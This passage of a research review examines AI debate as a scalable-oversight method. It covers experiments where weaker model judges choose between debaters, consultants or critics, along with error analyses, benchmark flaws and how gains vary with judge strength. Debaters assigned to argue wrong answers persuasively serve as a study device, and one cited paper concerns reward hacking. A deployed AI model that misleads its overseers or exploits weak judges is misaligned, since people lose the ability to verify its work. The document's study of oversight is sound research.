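Search probably accounts for most of the 28 points that model judges gained over answering alone. The lead over consultancy depends on having a second searcher with the opposite motive. This is a real benefit of debate and could matter wherever an AI system might hide evidence, but it is a smaller achievement than helping a judge follow a difficult argument. QuALITY offers little evidence that debate can do that.

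### What went wrong in the debates

Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each of the 161 wrong verdicts by human judges in the main test. About 60 of these were in debates. Michael and colleagues had done the same in their study of human debaters, where judges made about 24 errors in debates. The table gives the share of wrong debate verdicts with each cause. A verdict could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

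| Cause of the wrong verdict | Model debaters | Human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 26% | 21% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something | 25% | 38% |
| Correct answer hard to show with quotations | 26% | No such category |
| Correct answer only implied by the story | 14% | 4% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 5% | 29% |

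When model debaters lost while defending the correct answer, they had often failed to quote a line in the story that would have proved their case or disproved their opponent's. They also repeated quotations from earlier rounds. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, which was a cause of 74% of the errors with model consultants and 52% with human ones. Adding an opponent largely solves that problem, and the remaining errors in debate come mostly from honest debaters who searched the story badly.

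Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters are limiting accuracy, so better debaters should raise it. That is plausible, but on this task better debating would largely consist of better searching. Better searching can't fix the 26% of errors where quotations could hardly show the correct answer. Such questions may be common. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 QuALITY questions by hand and found that 28% called for interpretation or a reading of symbolism.

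The error analysis covered only wrong verdicts, and the researchers knew the correct answer when they looked for better quotations. In a story of 7,000 tokens, a reader who knows the answer can often find a stronger line than the debater chose. Honest debaters may have chosen quotations just as poorly in many debates they won. To show that poor quotations cause wrong verdicts, someone would have to rate the quotations from a sample of debates with correct verdicts in the same way, preferably without knowing the outcome.

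### Other hidden texts

Kenton and colleagues also hid two other kinds of text from the judge, including the Wikipedia articles behind BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. These articles are much shorter than QuALITY's stories, and the judge models probably know many of the facts already, so they may not need to see the article. A quotation can then confirm what the judge already believed, whereas in QuALITY it is often the judge's only evidence. Kenton and colleagues still saw many of the same overall patterns on BoolQ, and they recommend it as a quick first check of a new protocol.

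The other task uses GPQA, a set of very difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions written by experts. The hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. A science-fiction story has material for both sides, but this explanation directly supports the honest debater, who can quote from it. The dishonest debater has to find support for a wrong answer in the same text. A gain on this task shows that debate can pass a known answer on to a judge, but it gives much less evidence that debate can settle a question when the debaters have no such text.

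Across the three tasks combined, debate beat the unaided judge with every judge model except Gemma 7B. That exception doesn't fit easily with the simplest form of the search explanation, because Gemma 7B could use a whole article but gained nothing from the debaters' selections. On closed tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. The search explanation predicts this contrast, but the tasks also differ in subject, so the missing text may not be the only cause.

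GPQA allows a cleaner comparison because Kenton and colleagues also ran it as a closed task, without the explanations. The two versions use the same questions and differ mainly in whether the debaters have a text to quote. If debate's lead over the unaided judge is much larger with the explanations, the hidden text is the likely reason. But with 128 questions in each version, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between the two leads.

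## Do the results hold for mathematics, code, logic and science?

Khan and colleagues first ran debates on ordinary test questions, with nothing hidden from the judge, and moved to the QuALITY reading task after those debates failed to help. They describe these trials in an appendix, and one of the team gave more detail in a forum comment. Other researchers have since tried the same kinds of questions with stronger models.

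### The trials before QuALITY

In the first trials, two copies of GPT-4 argued for opposite answers, and a third read the arguments and chose between them. The questions came from ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions in school and college subjects. Khan and colleagues compared the judge with a single GPT-4 that answered without a debate, using whichever of four prompting methods gave the single model its best score. Debate did worse on nine of the benchmarks and better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

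Taking the best of four scores favours the single model a little, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. This might explain one or two narrow losses, but probably not nine.

GPT-4 answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on each of these benchmarks, so debate had more correct answers to overturn than mistakes to fix. A judge that gets 80 of 100 questions right alone, for example, would lose 8 if the arguments led it to abandon one correct answer in ten. It would then have to correct 8 of its 20 mistakes, or 40%, to break even. Dan Valentine, a co-author, wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that the transcripts seemed to add a lot of noise to the judge's decisions, and that this mostly lowered accuracy where the judge had been doing well.

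Khan and colleagues also tried debate on harder questions from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The debaters were the same model as the judge and didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal and give no accuracy figures for it.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. Claude 2 did no better on MMLU than it did alone. The researchers suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

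Valentine doesn't think these failures are strong evidence against debate, because the team spent only a few weeks on the experiments and trained no models. He would think less of the method if GPT-5 debaters, arguing before a GPT-4 judge with nothing hidden, did not raise the judge's accuracy on questions that GPT-5 answers much better than GPT-4.

The team tried about a dozen datasets before building its main experiments on QuALITY, the one where debate worked, so the 76% and 88% accuracies come from a favourable case. Valentine agreed with a critic that QuALITY is a narrow domain and said the team would add caveats to the paper's abstract.

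### Discussion and voting

Group discussion among models has much the same aim as the trials with GPT-4 in every role. Du and colleagues introduced one widely used version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which each copy of a model answers, reads the other copies' answers and then revises its own. Huang, Chen and colleagues reran this method with the original prompts in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They used all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, whereas Du and colleagues had used 100. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that revised their answers twice produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0%. This was better than a single response, which scored 76.7%, but worse than a majority vote among nine independent responses, which scored 88.2%.

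Most later comparisons had similar results. Choi and colleagues found in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that voting accounts for most of the gain from discussion. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested 23 open models and found that discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points where the task left room for improvement, but tied with or lost to a vote among nine samples while using 3.4 times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) that small models did at least as well when each one corrected its own answer as they did in discussion. In the exceptions, discussion beat voting by small margins. It scored 87.91% on a task of inferring product attributes in *MADIAVE* (2025), against 86.69% for a vote with the same number of model calls, and was only slightly better on average in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful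 Cases* (2026).

These results suggest that a fairer baseline for debate before a judge would let the unaided judge vote over several of its own answers. An unaided judge usually gives a single answer, while a debate takes many model calls. Voting might raise the score that debate has to beat.

### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test of judged debate. Each of its nine tasks had 128 questions with two answer options. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Five were closed tasks, in which the debaters and the judge had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage was that they may have been more capable. The ninth task included images, which the judge could also see.

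| Task | Type | Questions | Source of the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Hidden text | Long stories | Most tempting wrong answer |
| BoolQ | Hidden text | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | The opposite answer |
| GPQA with explanations | Hidden text | Expert-level science | Random wrong answer |
| GPQA | Closed | The same science questions, without explanations | Random wrong answer |
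| MMLU | Closed | School and college subjects | Random wrong answer |
| TruthfulQA | Closed | Questions that invite common falsehoods | Random wrong answer |
| GSM8KQA | Closed | School maths problems | Program with a wrong result |
| PrOntoQA | Closed | Artificial logic puzzles | Correct reasoning with statements negated |
| MMMU | Images | College subjects | Random wrong answer |

For the maths task, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs to solve each problem. The two answer options were a program that produced the right result and one that did not. These programs are the only code in the study, although Kenton and colleagues list coding among the abilities they tested.

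The debates kept the three rounds and the 150-word limit that Khan and colleagues used. Of the four judge models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so on MMMU the judge was the same model as the debaters. The study took about five million model calls.

Debate beat consultancy on the hidden-text and closed tasks. The result on MMMU, the image task, is less certain. Kenton and colleagues say in the main text that consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods on MMMU, but in an appendix they exclude it from the tasks on which debate and consultancy clearly differ. With one image task and 128 questions, it is safer to treat debate's lead there as unconfirmed.

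Debate did better than a judge answering alone on the hidden-text tasks, but this lead did not carry over to the closed tasks. Only one of the four judge models did significantly better with debate on the closed tasks (p = 0.037), and two did worse. The one significant result is weak evidence, because the usual correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125. On the image task, debate and the unaided judge did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). The results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also fit this mixed pattern on questions where the judge can see everything.

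On closed tasks, judges were about as accurate with a debate as they were alone, and less accurate with a consultant. Debate therefore seems to have beaten consultancy because a single adviser who was wrong half the time lowered judges' accuracy, and adding an opponent roughly restored it.

Valentine had hoped someone would test the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges beyond QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues held 512 one-turn debates between five debaters of different strength and rated each debater from its wins and losses. They found a modest link, which came mainly from the hidden-text tasks. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little, probably because a judge who can see the whole question depends less on what the debaters write.

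### Why judges failed on logic and truthfulness

Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Half were about logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, which typically give a list of simple facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and ask whether some conclusion about Fae follows. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge didn't make use of this.

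Better debaters could fix the poor quotations behind most of the QuALITY errors, but not the logic errors, which are therefore more troubling for a method that relies on the judge recognising a flaw once somebody points it out. However, the sample contains only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how many other logic puzzles the judge got right because an opponent pointed out a flaw.

The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA questions. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by reading them in a way that suited its answer. In two debates, the judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater drew its attention to only part of the question. The honest debater argued badly in another two. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, the question could not be settled without outside information.

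Unlike QuALITY, the TruthfulQA task had no filter for ambiguous questions, so some of the difference between the two kinds of task may come from the quality of the questions rather than the missing text.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training also helps explain why their study found no gain from debate over direct question answering. Developers train and select chat models largely for answering questions directly, so weighing two opposing arguments may be unfamiliar to these models. If so, training judges on debates could produce a gain.

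### When both answers are wrong

In all of these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. A judge who finds a serious flaw in one answer can pick the other without checking it. This makes the test easier than real supervision, where an AI system and its opponent may both be wrong and the judge should reject both.

Even in open debate, another protocol in the same study, one debater defends the option the model would choose and the other must defend the remaining one. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the wrong option on 16% of the closed questions and 29% of the image questions. If both copies had been free to choose, they would probably have defended the same wrong answer on many of these questions, leaving the judge no correct answer to pick.

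The original 2018 proposal allows this case, but one agent still has to win. When both are wrong, training therefore rewards a wrong answer unless the judge can reject both.

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako had debaters write their own solutions and let the judge accept both, one or neither. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles about patterns in grids. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge.

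Some runs had two proposers, each defending its own solution. Others used proposer-critic debate, in which a second model comments on a single solution. In the matching consultancies, either one model defended its solution or two models defended theirs without interacting. No model had to defend an assigned answer, so consultancy was a stronger baseline than in the earlier experiments.

Across 16 combinations of dataset, model family, sampling method and number of proposers, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in 4 and did better in 1. The exception was ARC-AGI with a single proposer, when Elasky and Nakasako used the best of four GPT-5-mini samples for each speech. In that case, the judge was right 80.1% of the time with debate and 75.0% with consultancy.

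Judges who saw only the proposed solutions did at least as well as judges who also saw the arguments in nearly every condition. Any improvement over a judge working alone therefore came from seeing a stronger model's solution. This complicates Valentine's proposed test, because a judge could beat its own unaided score after a debate even if the arguments contributed nothing.

The largest gap appeared in the coding runs with two GPT-5-mini proposers. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after two separate consultancies. The judge accepted 90% of all incorrect solutions in these runs after debates, 39% after consultancies and 30% when it saw only the code.

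Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They also compared verdicts with those of the judge who saw only the code. Consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the verdicts that debate changed, 76% became less accurate. If the rest all became more accurate, debate lowered the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

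### How far to trust the 11% figure

Both proposers solved the coding problem in 82% of these runs, so the 11% applies to fewer than a fifth of them. The benchmark raises a more serious doubt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) attributes the 90% acceptance rate to faulty problem descriptions and tests in BigCodeBench. An automated review in the paper flagged at least one fault in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 problems.

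One problem asks for a function that produces a series for a range of dates, including both the first and last dates. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, and the judge accepted it. The test failed both solutions, so the experiment counted a sensible verdict as an error.

Such faults matter most in the rounds where both solutions fail. A strong model solves most of the sound problems, so broken problems will be overrepresented among those that defeat two attempts. If debate helped the judge see that the code matched the description, but a bad test marked that code wrong, the judge's improvement would look like gullibility.

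It is unclear how many faulty problems were included in the runs behind the 11%. Elasky and Nakasako say they used a cleaned version of the benchmark, after finding 171 problems with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions. In a later paper, Elasky and colleagues wrote that the same runs used the original version. The choice of version could matter a lot, since the cleaning raised the accuracy of the judge's verdicts by 20 to 25 points.

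Bad tests can't explain the whole result, however. Debate did significantly worse than consultancy in six of the eight comparisons with two proposers. Only four of the eight used code, so at least two of the six were on ARC-AGI, whose puzzles have an exact target grid and no written description or tests that could be wrong. Debate with two proposers probably does make these judges accept more wrong answers, but the 50-point gap is not a reliable measure of how many more.

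The format may be part of the problem, since showing judges two rival solutions encourages them to pick a winner. Elasky and colleagues later used a single proposer and a critic free to agree or disagree, and judges did better with this setup than with consultancy in three of five model pairings.

They also tried competition-style mathematics problems, which a program grades by the final answer, but dropped them after a pilot. In one debate, the proposer gave 300 as the answer to a puzzle about 25 students and their candies. The critic agreed, saying the arithmetic was verified, but the official answer was different. In another, the final answer was correct, but the critic had accepted a key step without checking it. Grading by the final answer would count the second debate as a success, although the critic had failed to check the reasoning properly in both. To test whether debate exposes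 bad reasoning in mathematics, researchers would need to grade the steps as well as the final answer.

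## Does debate's advantage shrink as the judge gets stronger?

In experiments with weak judges, a smaller or older model stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. Nobody knows how far ahead of people those systems will be, so it matters how debate's effect changes with the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Most researchers who study this use the same debaters with different judges.

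A stronger judge is generally more accurate after a debate, but it can gain less from the debate. The gain is the judge's accuracy after a debate minus its accuracy alone. Suppose a weak judge goes from 60% alone to 75% after a debate, and a stronger judge goes from 85% to 88%. Debate adds 15 points for the weak judge and 3 for the stronger one.

On a closed task, the gain from debate could fall steadily as judges get stronger, because the weakest judges have the most to learn. It could also be largest for judges of middling strength, because a judge much weaker than the debaters may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, while a judge as able as the debaters could have worked out most of what they say without them.

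As AI systems improve, people become weaker judges relative to them. If debate's advantage shrinks steadily as the judge gets stronger, debate would become more useful for supervision as this gap widens. But if only middling judges gain, debate could stop helping once the gap is large enough.

### Four judges on closed tasks

Debate did not affect all four judges that Kenton and colleagues tested in the same way. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro with its accuracy when it answered alone.

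| Judge | Closed tasks | Hidden-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse with debate | No better with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate (p = 0.037) | Better with debate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Better with debate |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse with debate | Better with debate |

Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate on closed tasks when it answered alone, although it should have gained the most from debate if the gain fell steadily with judge strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did better alone, as GPT-4 had in the early trials by Khan and colleagues. The only significant gain on closed tasks went to a judge between Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in strength, which fits the idea that debate helps judges in a middle range.

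Kenton and colleagues set aside the results from their weakest and strongest judges. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any protocol, and that we learn little about supervising a stronger system from a judge equal to the debaters. Based on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, they conclude that debate has a small benefit or none on closed tasks.

Setting aside Gemini 1.5 Pro is reasonable, but Gemma 7B's result is harder to dismiss because debate is meant for judges much weaker than the debaters. A person supervising a much more capable system might be a similarly weak judge.

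Four judges are too few to show whether there is a middle range. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good judges, so the experiment covers only three levels of strength, with one model at each end. One of these two judges has a p-value below 5% and the other has one above it, but that doesn't show that they differed. Gemma 7B may also have done badly for reasons other than general ability, such as trouble with long transcripts.

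Replacing the judge also changes both the judge's ability and the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the judge and replacing the debaters. The judge's accuracy without debate then stays the same, so any change in its accuracy after a debate is a change in the gain from debate. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters this way, and the judge's accuracy on closed tasks changed little. A second judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, gave broadly similar results. This is only weak evidence that the gap doesn't matter, because the debaters were closely matched on those tasks.

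When the model could choose which answer to defend, weaker judges were also less accurate on closed tasks with open debate than with open consultancy. The strongest judge was about equally accurate with both. A judge that always believed the consultant would have been right on 84% of these questions, so an opponent gives a weak judge reasons to doubt an adviser that is usually right.

Open debate's one clear advantage was that weak judges caught many more of the model's wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues consider this the more important ability for training, because a judge that believes whatever the consultant says will reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

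Other comparisons by judge strength are scarcer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two models settle their disagreement step by step and give the judge a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with the collaborative protocol, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. This fits the idea that a weak judge struggles to decide between two opposing cases, but it doesn't show whether any judge did better with debate than alone. The results also come from only one pair of debating models, because the researchers left out a second pair whose results didn't vary with the judge's ability.

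Two other results are harder to place on the same scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra rounds of debate helped more when the researchers weakened the judge, but they were also training the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the same debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy before and after the debate. People improved, but weaker models did not.

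### Five pairs of debaters and judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues investigated what makes a judge benefit from proposer-critic debate. One model proposes a solution, a copy of it acts as the critic, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a consultancy with the same proposer and no critic.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, a dataset with improved test cases, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. Working alone, each judge solved fewer problems than its debaters. The gap was large on the puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. On the programming problems, the debaters led by 9 to 13 percentage points.

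The judges were scored with macro-F1 because accuracy can overstate how good a judge is when it accepts everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate but catches none of the mistakes.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. For correct solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The judge that accepts everything has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for incorrect solutions is 0 because it never rejects any, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

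The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points, where 100 is a perfect score. The other columns give accuracies, calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong verdicts. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no arguments.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
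| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The 95% intervals for the gains are about 10 to 18 points for the first pair, and about 6 to 23 and 6 to 26 for the two puzzle pairs, which had far fewer questions. Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from the first pair, where the gain fell to 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt. For the last two pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points or more, so smaller gains remain possible.

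These gains in macro-F1 are larger than the corresponding gains in accuracy. The first pair's 14-point gain corresponds to a 7.4-point rise in accuracy, from 80.5% to 87.9%. For the two puzzle pairs, accuracy rises by about 11 points. Macro-F1 rises more because wrong solutions count for half of the score, although they made up well under half of the total.

Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong solution was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while the share that rejected a correct one differed by less than 3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more useful kind of improvement because accepting a wrong solution during training rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

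### A better critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The accuracies in the table support the condition about the critic. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than its judge alone. The gpt-oss-120B critic was less accurate than its judge, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 1.5 points more accurate than its judge.

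Other measures of ability predict the results less well. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, yet debate helped only in the Qwen pair. The study also rules out the simpler explanation that debate works because models are better at checking solutions than at writing them, since this was true of the debaters in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing.

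The critic's freedom to choose its side also matters. A critic that is right 90% of the time and free to agree is a useful adviser. In the earlier experiments with assigned answers, one debater always had to defend the wrong side, so the judge could not simply trust either debater. Elasky and colleagues say their test doesn't translate cleanly to those experiments.

### The same debates with a stronger judge

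The most direct evidence that the gain shrinks comes from an appendix to the study. Elasky and colleagues kept the solutions and arguments from the existing debates by Qwen3.5-122B and had a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself, give new verdicts. The table gives the macro-F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
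| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Debate's gain over consultancy, from unrounded scores | +14.0 | +3.3 |

With the stronger judge, debate's gain over consultancy fell by about three-quarters, though it remained significant (p = 0.008). With a simpler judge prompt, the stronger judge's gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate's gain over the judge that saw only the solution fell from about 17 points to under 4.

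The two judges scored almost the same after debate, so the stronger one gained less only because it did better without debate. Both finished slightly below the critic, whose macro-F1 was about 86 by the study's counts. In this setup, the critic's skill seems to limit the judge's score, and a stronger judge starts closer to that limit. This is an exception, since accuracy after debate generally rises with the judge's ability.

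Qwen3.5-122B gained a little from judging debates between copies of itself, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on closed tasks when it judged copies of itself. The tasks may explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between two answers, and one debater was assigned to argue for the wrong one. Qwen3.5-122B accepted or rejected a single solution with help from a critic that gave its own view.

A critic that is a copy of the judge also provides a second opinion from the same model. The small gain might therefore come from combining two attempts at checking, as voting does, but the study had no voting baseline.

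This experiment covers only the upper half of the range. The researchers also tried replacing Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, with Qwen3.5-4B, but they did not report the new judge's scores because it got stuck repeating itself so often.

### Judges that check

To measure whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts using a fixed list of questions. One question was whether the judge had itself worked through the solution or relied on what the debaters wrote. The figures below cover only correct verdicts.

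After debates, the judges in the three pairs that gained had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of these verdicts. The gpt-oss-20B judge did so in 82% after consultancy and 31% after debate. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%, but this could be chance because each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. When Qwen3-4B saw only the solution, it checked in 61% of correct verdicts. Adding just the critic's opening statement lowered this to 25%, a clearer drop.

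One programming problem in the study shows how well checking can work. It asks for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program would accept a total of 3. When Qwen3.5-35B was given only the program, it reran the problem's examples and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct lower limit. The judge then derived the limit itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

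In one problem where the judge failed to check, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic named this input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote in a table that the program treats 0 as a special case, which it does not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. As in the logic puzzles that Kenton and colleagues examined, the critic pointed to the flaw and the judge didn't use it.

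Checking also helps only if the judge is good at it. Qwen3.5-35B nearly always did its own checking, but it once rejected a correct program that both debaters had accepted, because it missed a line that prevented the supposed bug. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before a verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that weaker judges, when asked to do this, ignored better reasoning from the debaters. A weak judge might therefore do better by trusting the debaters than by checking their claims badly.

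The evidence that checking caused the gains is weaker than the evidence about the critic. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic had little or no advantage, so even a careful judge would have gained little from it. No pair combined a much better critic with a judge that rarely checked, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself, so the study can't separate the effects of the two conditions.

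In the three pairs that gained, a judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have scored 89.4%, 90.9% and 78.1%, compared with actual scores after debate of 87.9%, 91.7% and 80.7%. Copying the critic would have worked almost as well as checking its verdict, at least when critics were told they could win by agreeing with a correct solution. A judge would probably need to check more if a critic were trying to deceive it, but the study did not test this.

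The measurements also depend on one automated reviewer, which belongs to the same model family as one of the judges, Opus 4.5. No human checked its labels against a second reading. A constant bias would affect consultancy and debate alike, so the sharp drop for gpt-oss-20B is probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Is there a minimum strength?

The three pairs that gained were also the most capable in the study. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online summary of the study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore offer another interpretation, that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of ability. They added this interpretation after readers told them their original summary undersold the results.

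The results fit this reading only loosely. Of the five judges, gpt-oss-20B was the most accurate at checking solutions without arguments and Opus 4.5 the least, yet debate helped Opus 4.5 and not gpt-oss-20B. Any threshold would therefore have to concern general ability or skill at using arguments, rather than skill at checking solutions without them.

If both the threshold and the critic's advantage matter, debate again helps only judges in a middle range of strength, because a judge below the threshold can't use a good critic and a judge as accurate as the critic doesn't need one. The Qwen models show something like this on the code problems. Debate did nothing for Qwen3-4B, helped Qwen3.5-35B a lot and helped Qwen3.5-122B a little. But Qwen3-4B had weaker debaters than the other two, so its result may come from a poor critic instead of a weak judge.

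The choice of tasks makes the explanation harder to test, because Elasky and colleagues tried the strongest models only on puzzles and the open models only on code. Both puzzle pairs gained, but only one of the three code pairs did, so part of the pattern could come from the kind of problem. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in ability, and with only five pairs they call their explanation a hypothesis. They also derived it from these same results, so it still needs to be tested on new pairs of models.

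### A test before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge before using debate to label answers. The test has two parts:

- **The critic's advantage.** Take a small set of answers from the intended task whose correctness is known. Measure how well the critic sorts them into correct and incorrect, and how well the judge does so without arguments.
- **The judge's behaviour.** Run short debates on the same kind of question and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only summarises them.

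If the critic has no advantage, or the judge doesn't check its claims, they expect more rounds of debate to be of little use.

If the critic and judge give different verdicts on 20 of 100 labelled answers, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy is about 9 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect an advantage of 11 to 15 points, like those in the successful pairs, but not to tell a 3-point advantage from none.

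This test works for tasks such as programming, where people can get reliable labels for a sample and want to save effort on the rest. It is much less useful for the problem debate was designed to solve, since people may have no correct labels for questions beyond their own ability. They could run the test on easier questions, but a critic's advantage there might not carry over to harder ones.

### Ratings for thirteen models

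*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many more judges. It paired 13 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, as judges and debaters in three-round debates. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets, QuALITY, BoolQ, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA. The paper measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

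They treated each debate as a contest that the judge wins by choosing the correct answer and the debaters win if it chooses the wrong one. From the results, they calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one as a judge and one as a debater. A judge rated 400 points above the debaters is expected to win about 91% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general ability, while its rating as a debater stayed flat. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, and both ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective even against very persuasive debaters.

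The study's judge ratings measure accuracy after a debate but not how well each judge does alone. More capable models usually answer better without help too, so the ratings would rise even if debate added nothing. The study therefore supports the claim that stronger judges are more accurate after debates, but it can't show whether debate helps them more or less than it helps weaker judges.

The flat debater ratings are evidence about the gain, because a debater model wins only when the judge is wrong. If stronger debaters made judges more accurate, their ratings would fall. Based on the results of Khan and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues, we would expect such a fall on QuALITY. But with only 20 questions per dataset, Engels and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

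They also estimated how well supervision would work through a chain of models, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, and they chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. When the supervised system was 400 rating points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for three other kinds of oversight.

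Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of the four, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin between two answers, while random play in the other three games almost never wins. Debate's rate is also extrapolated to a 400-point gap, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

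## Do results with model judges match results with human judges?

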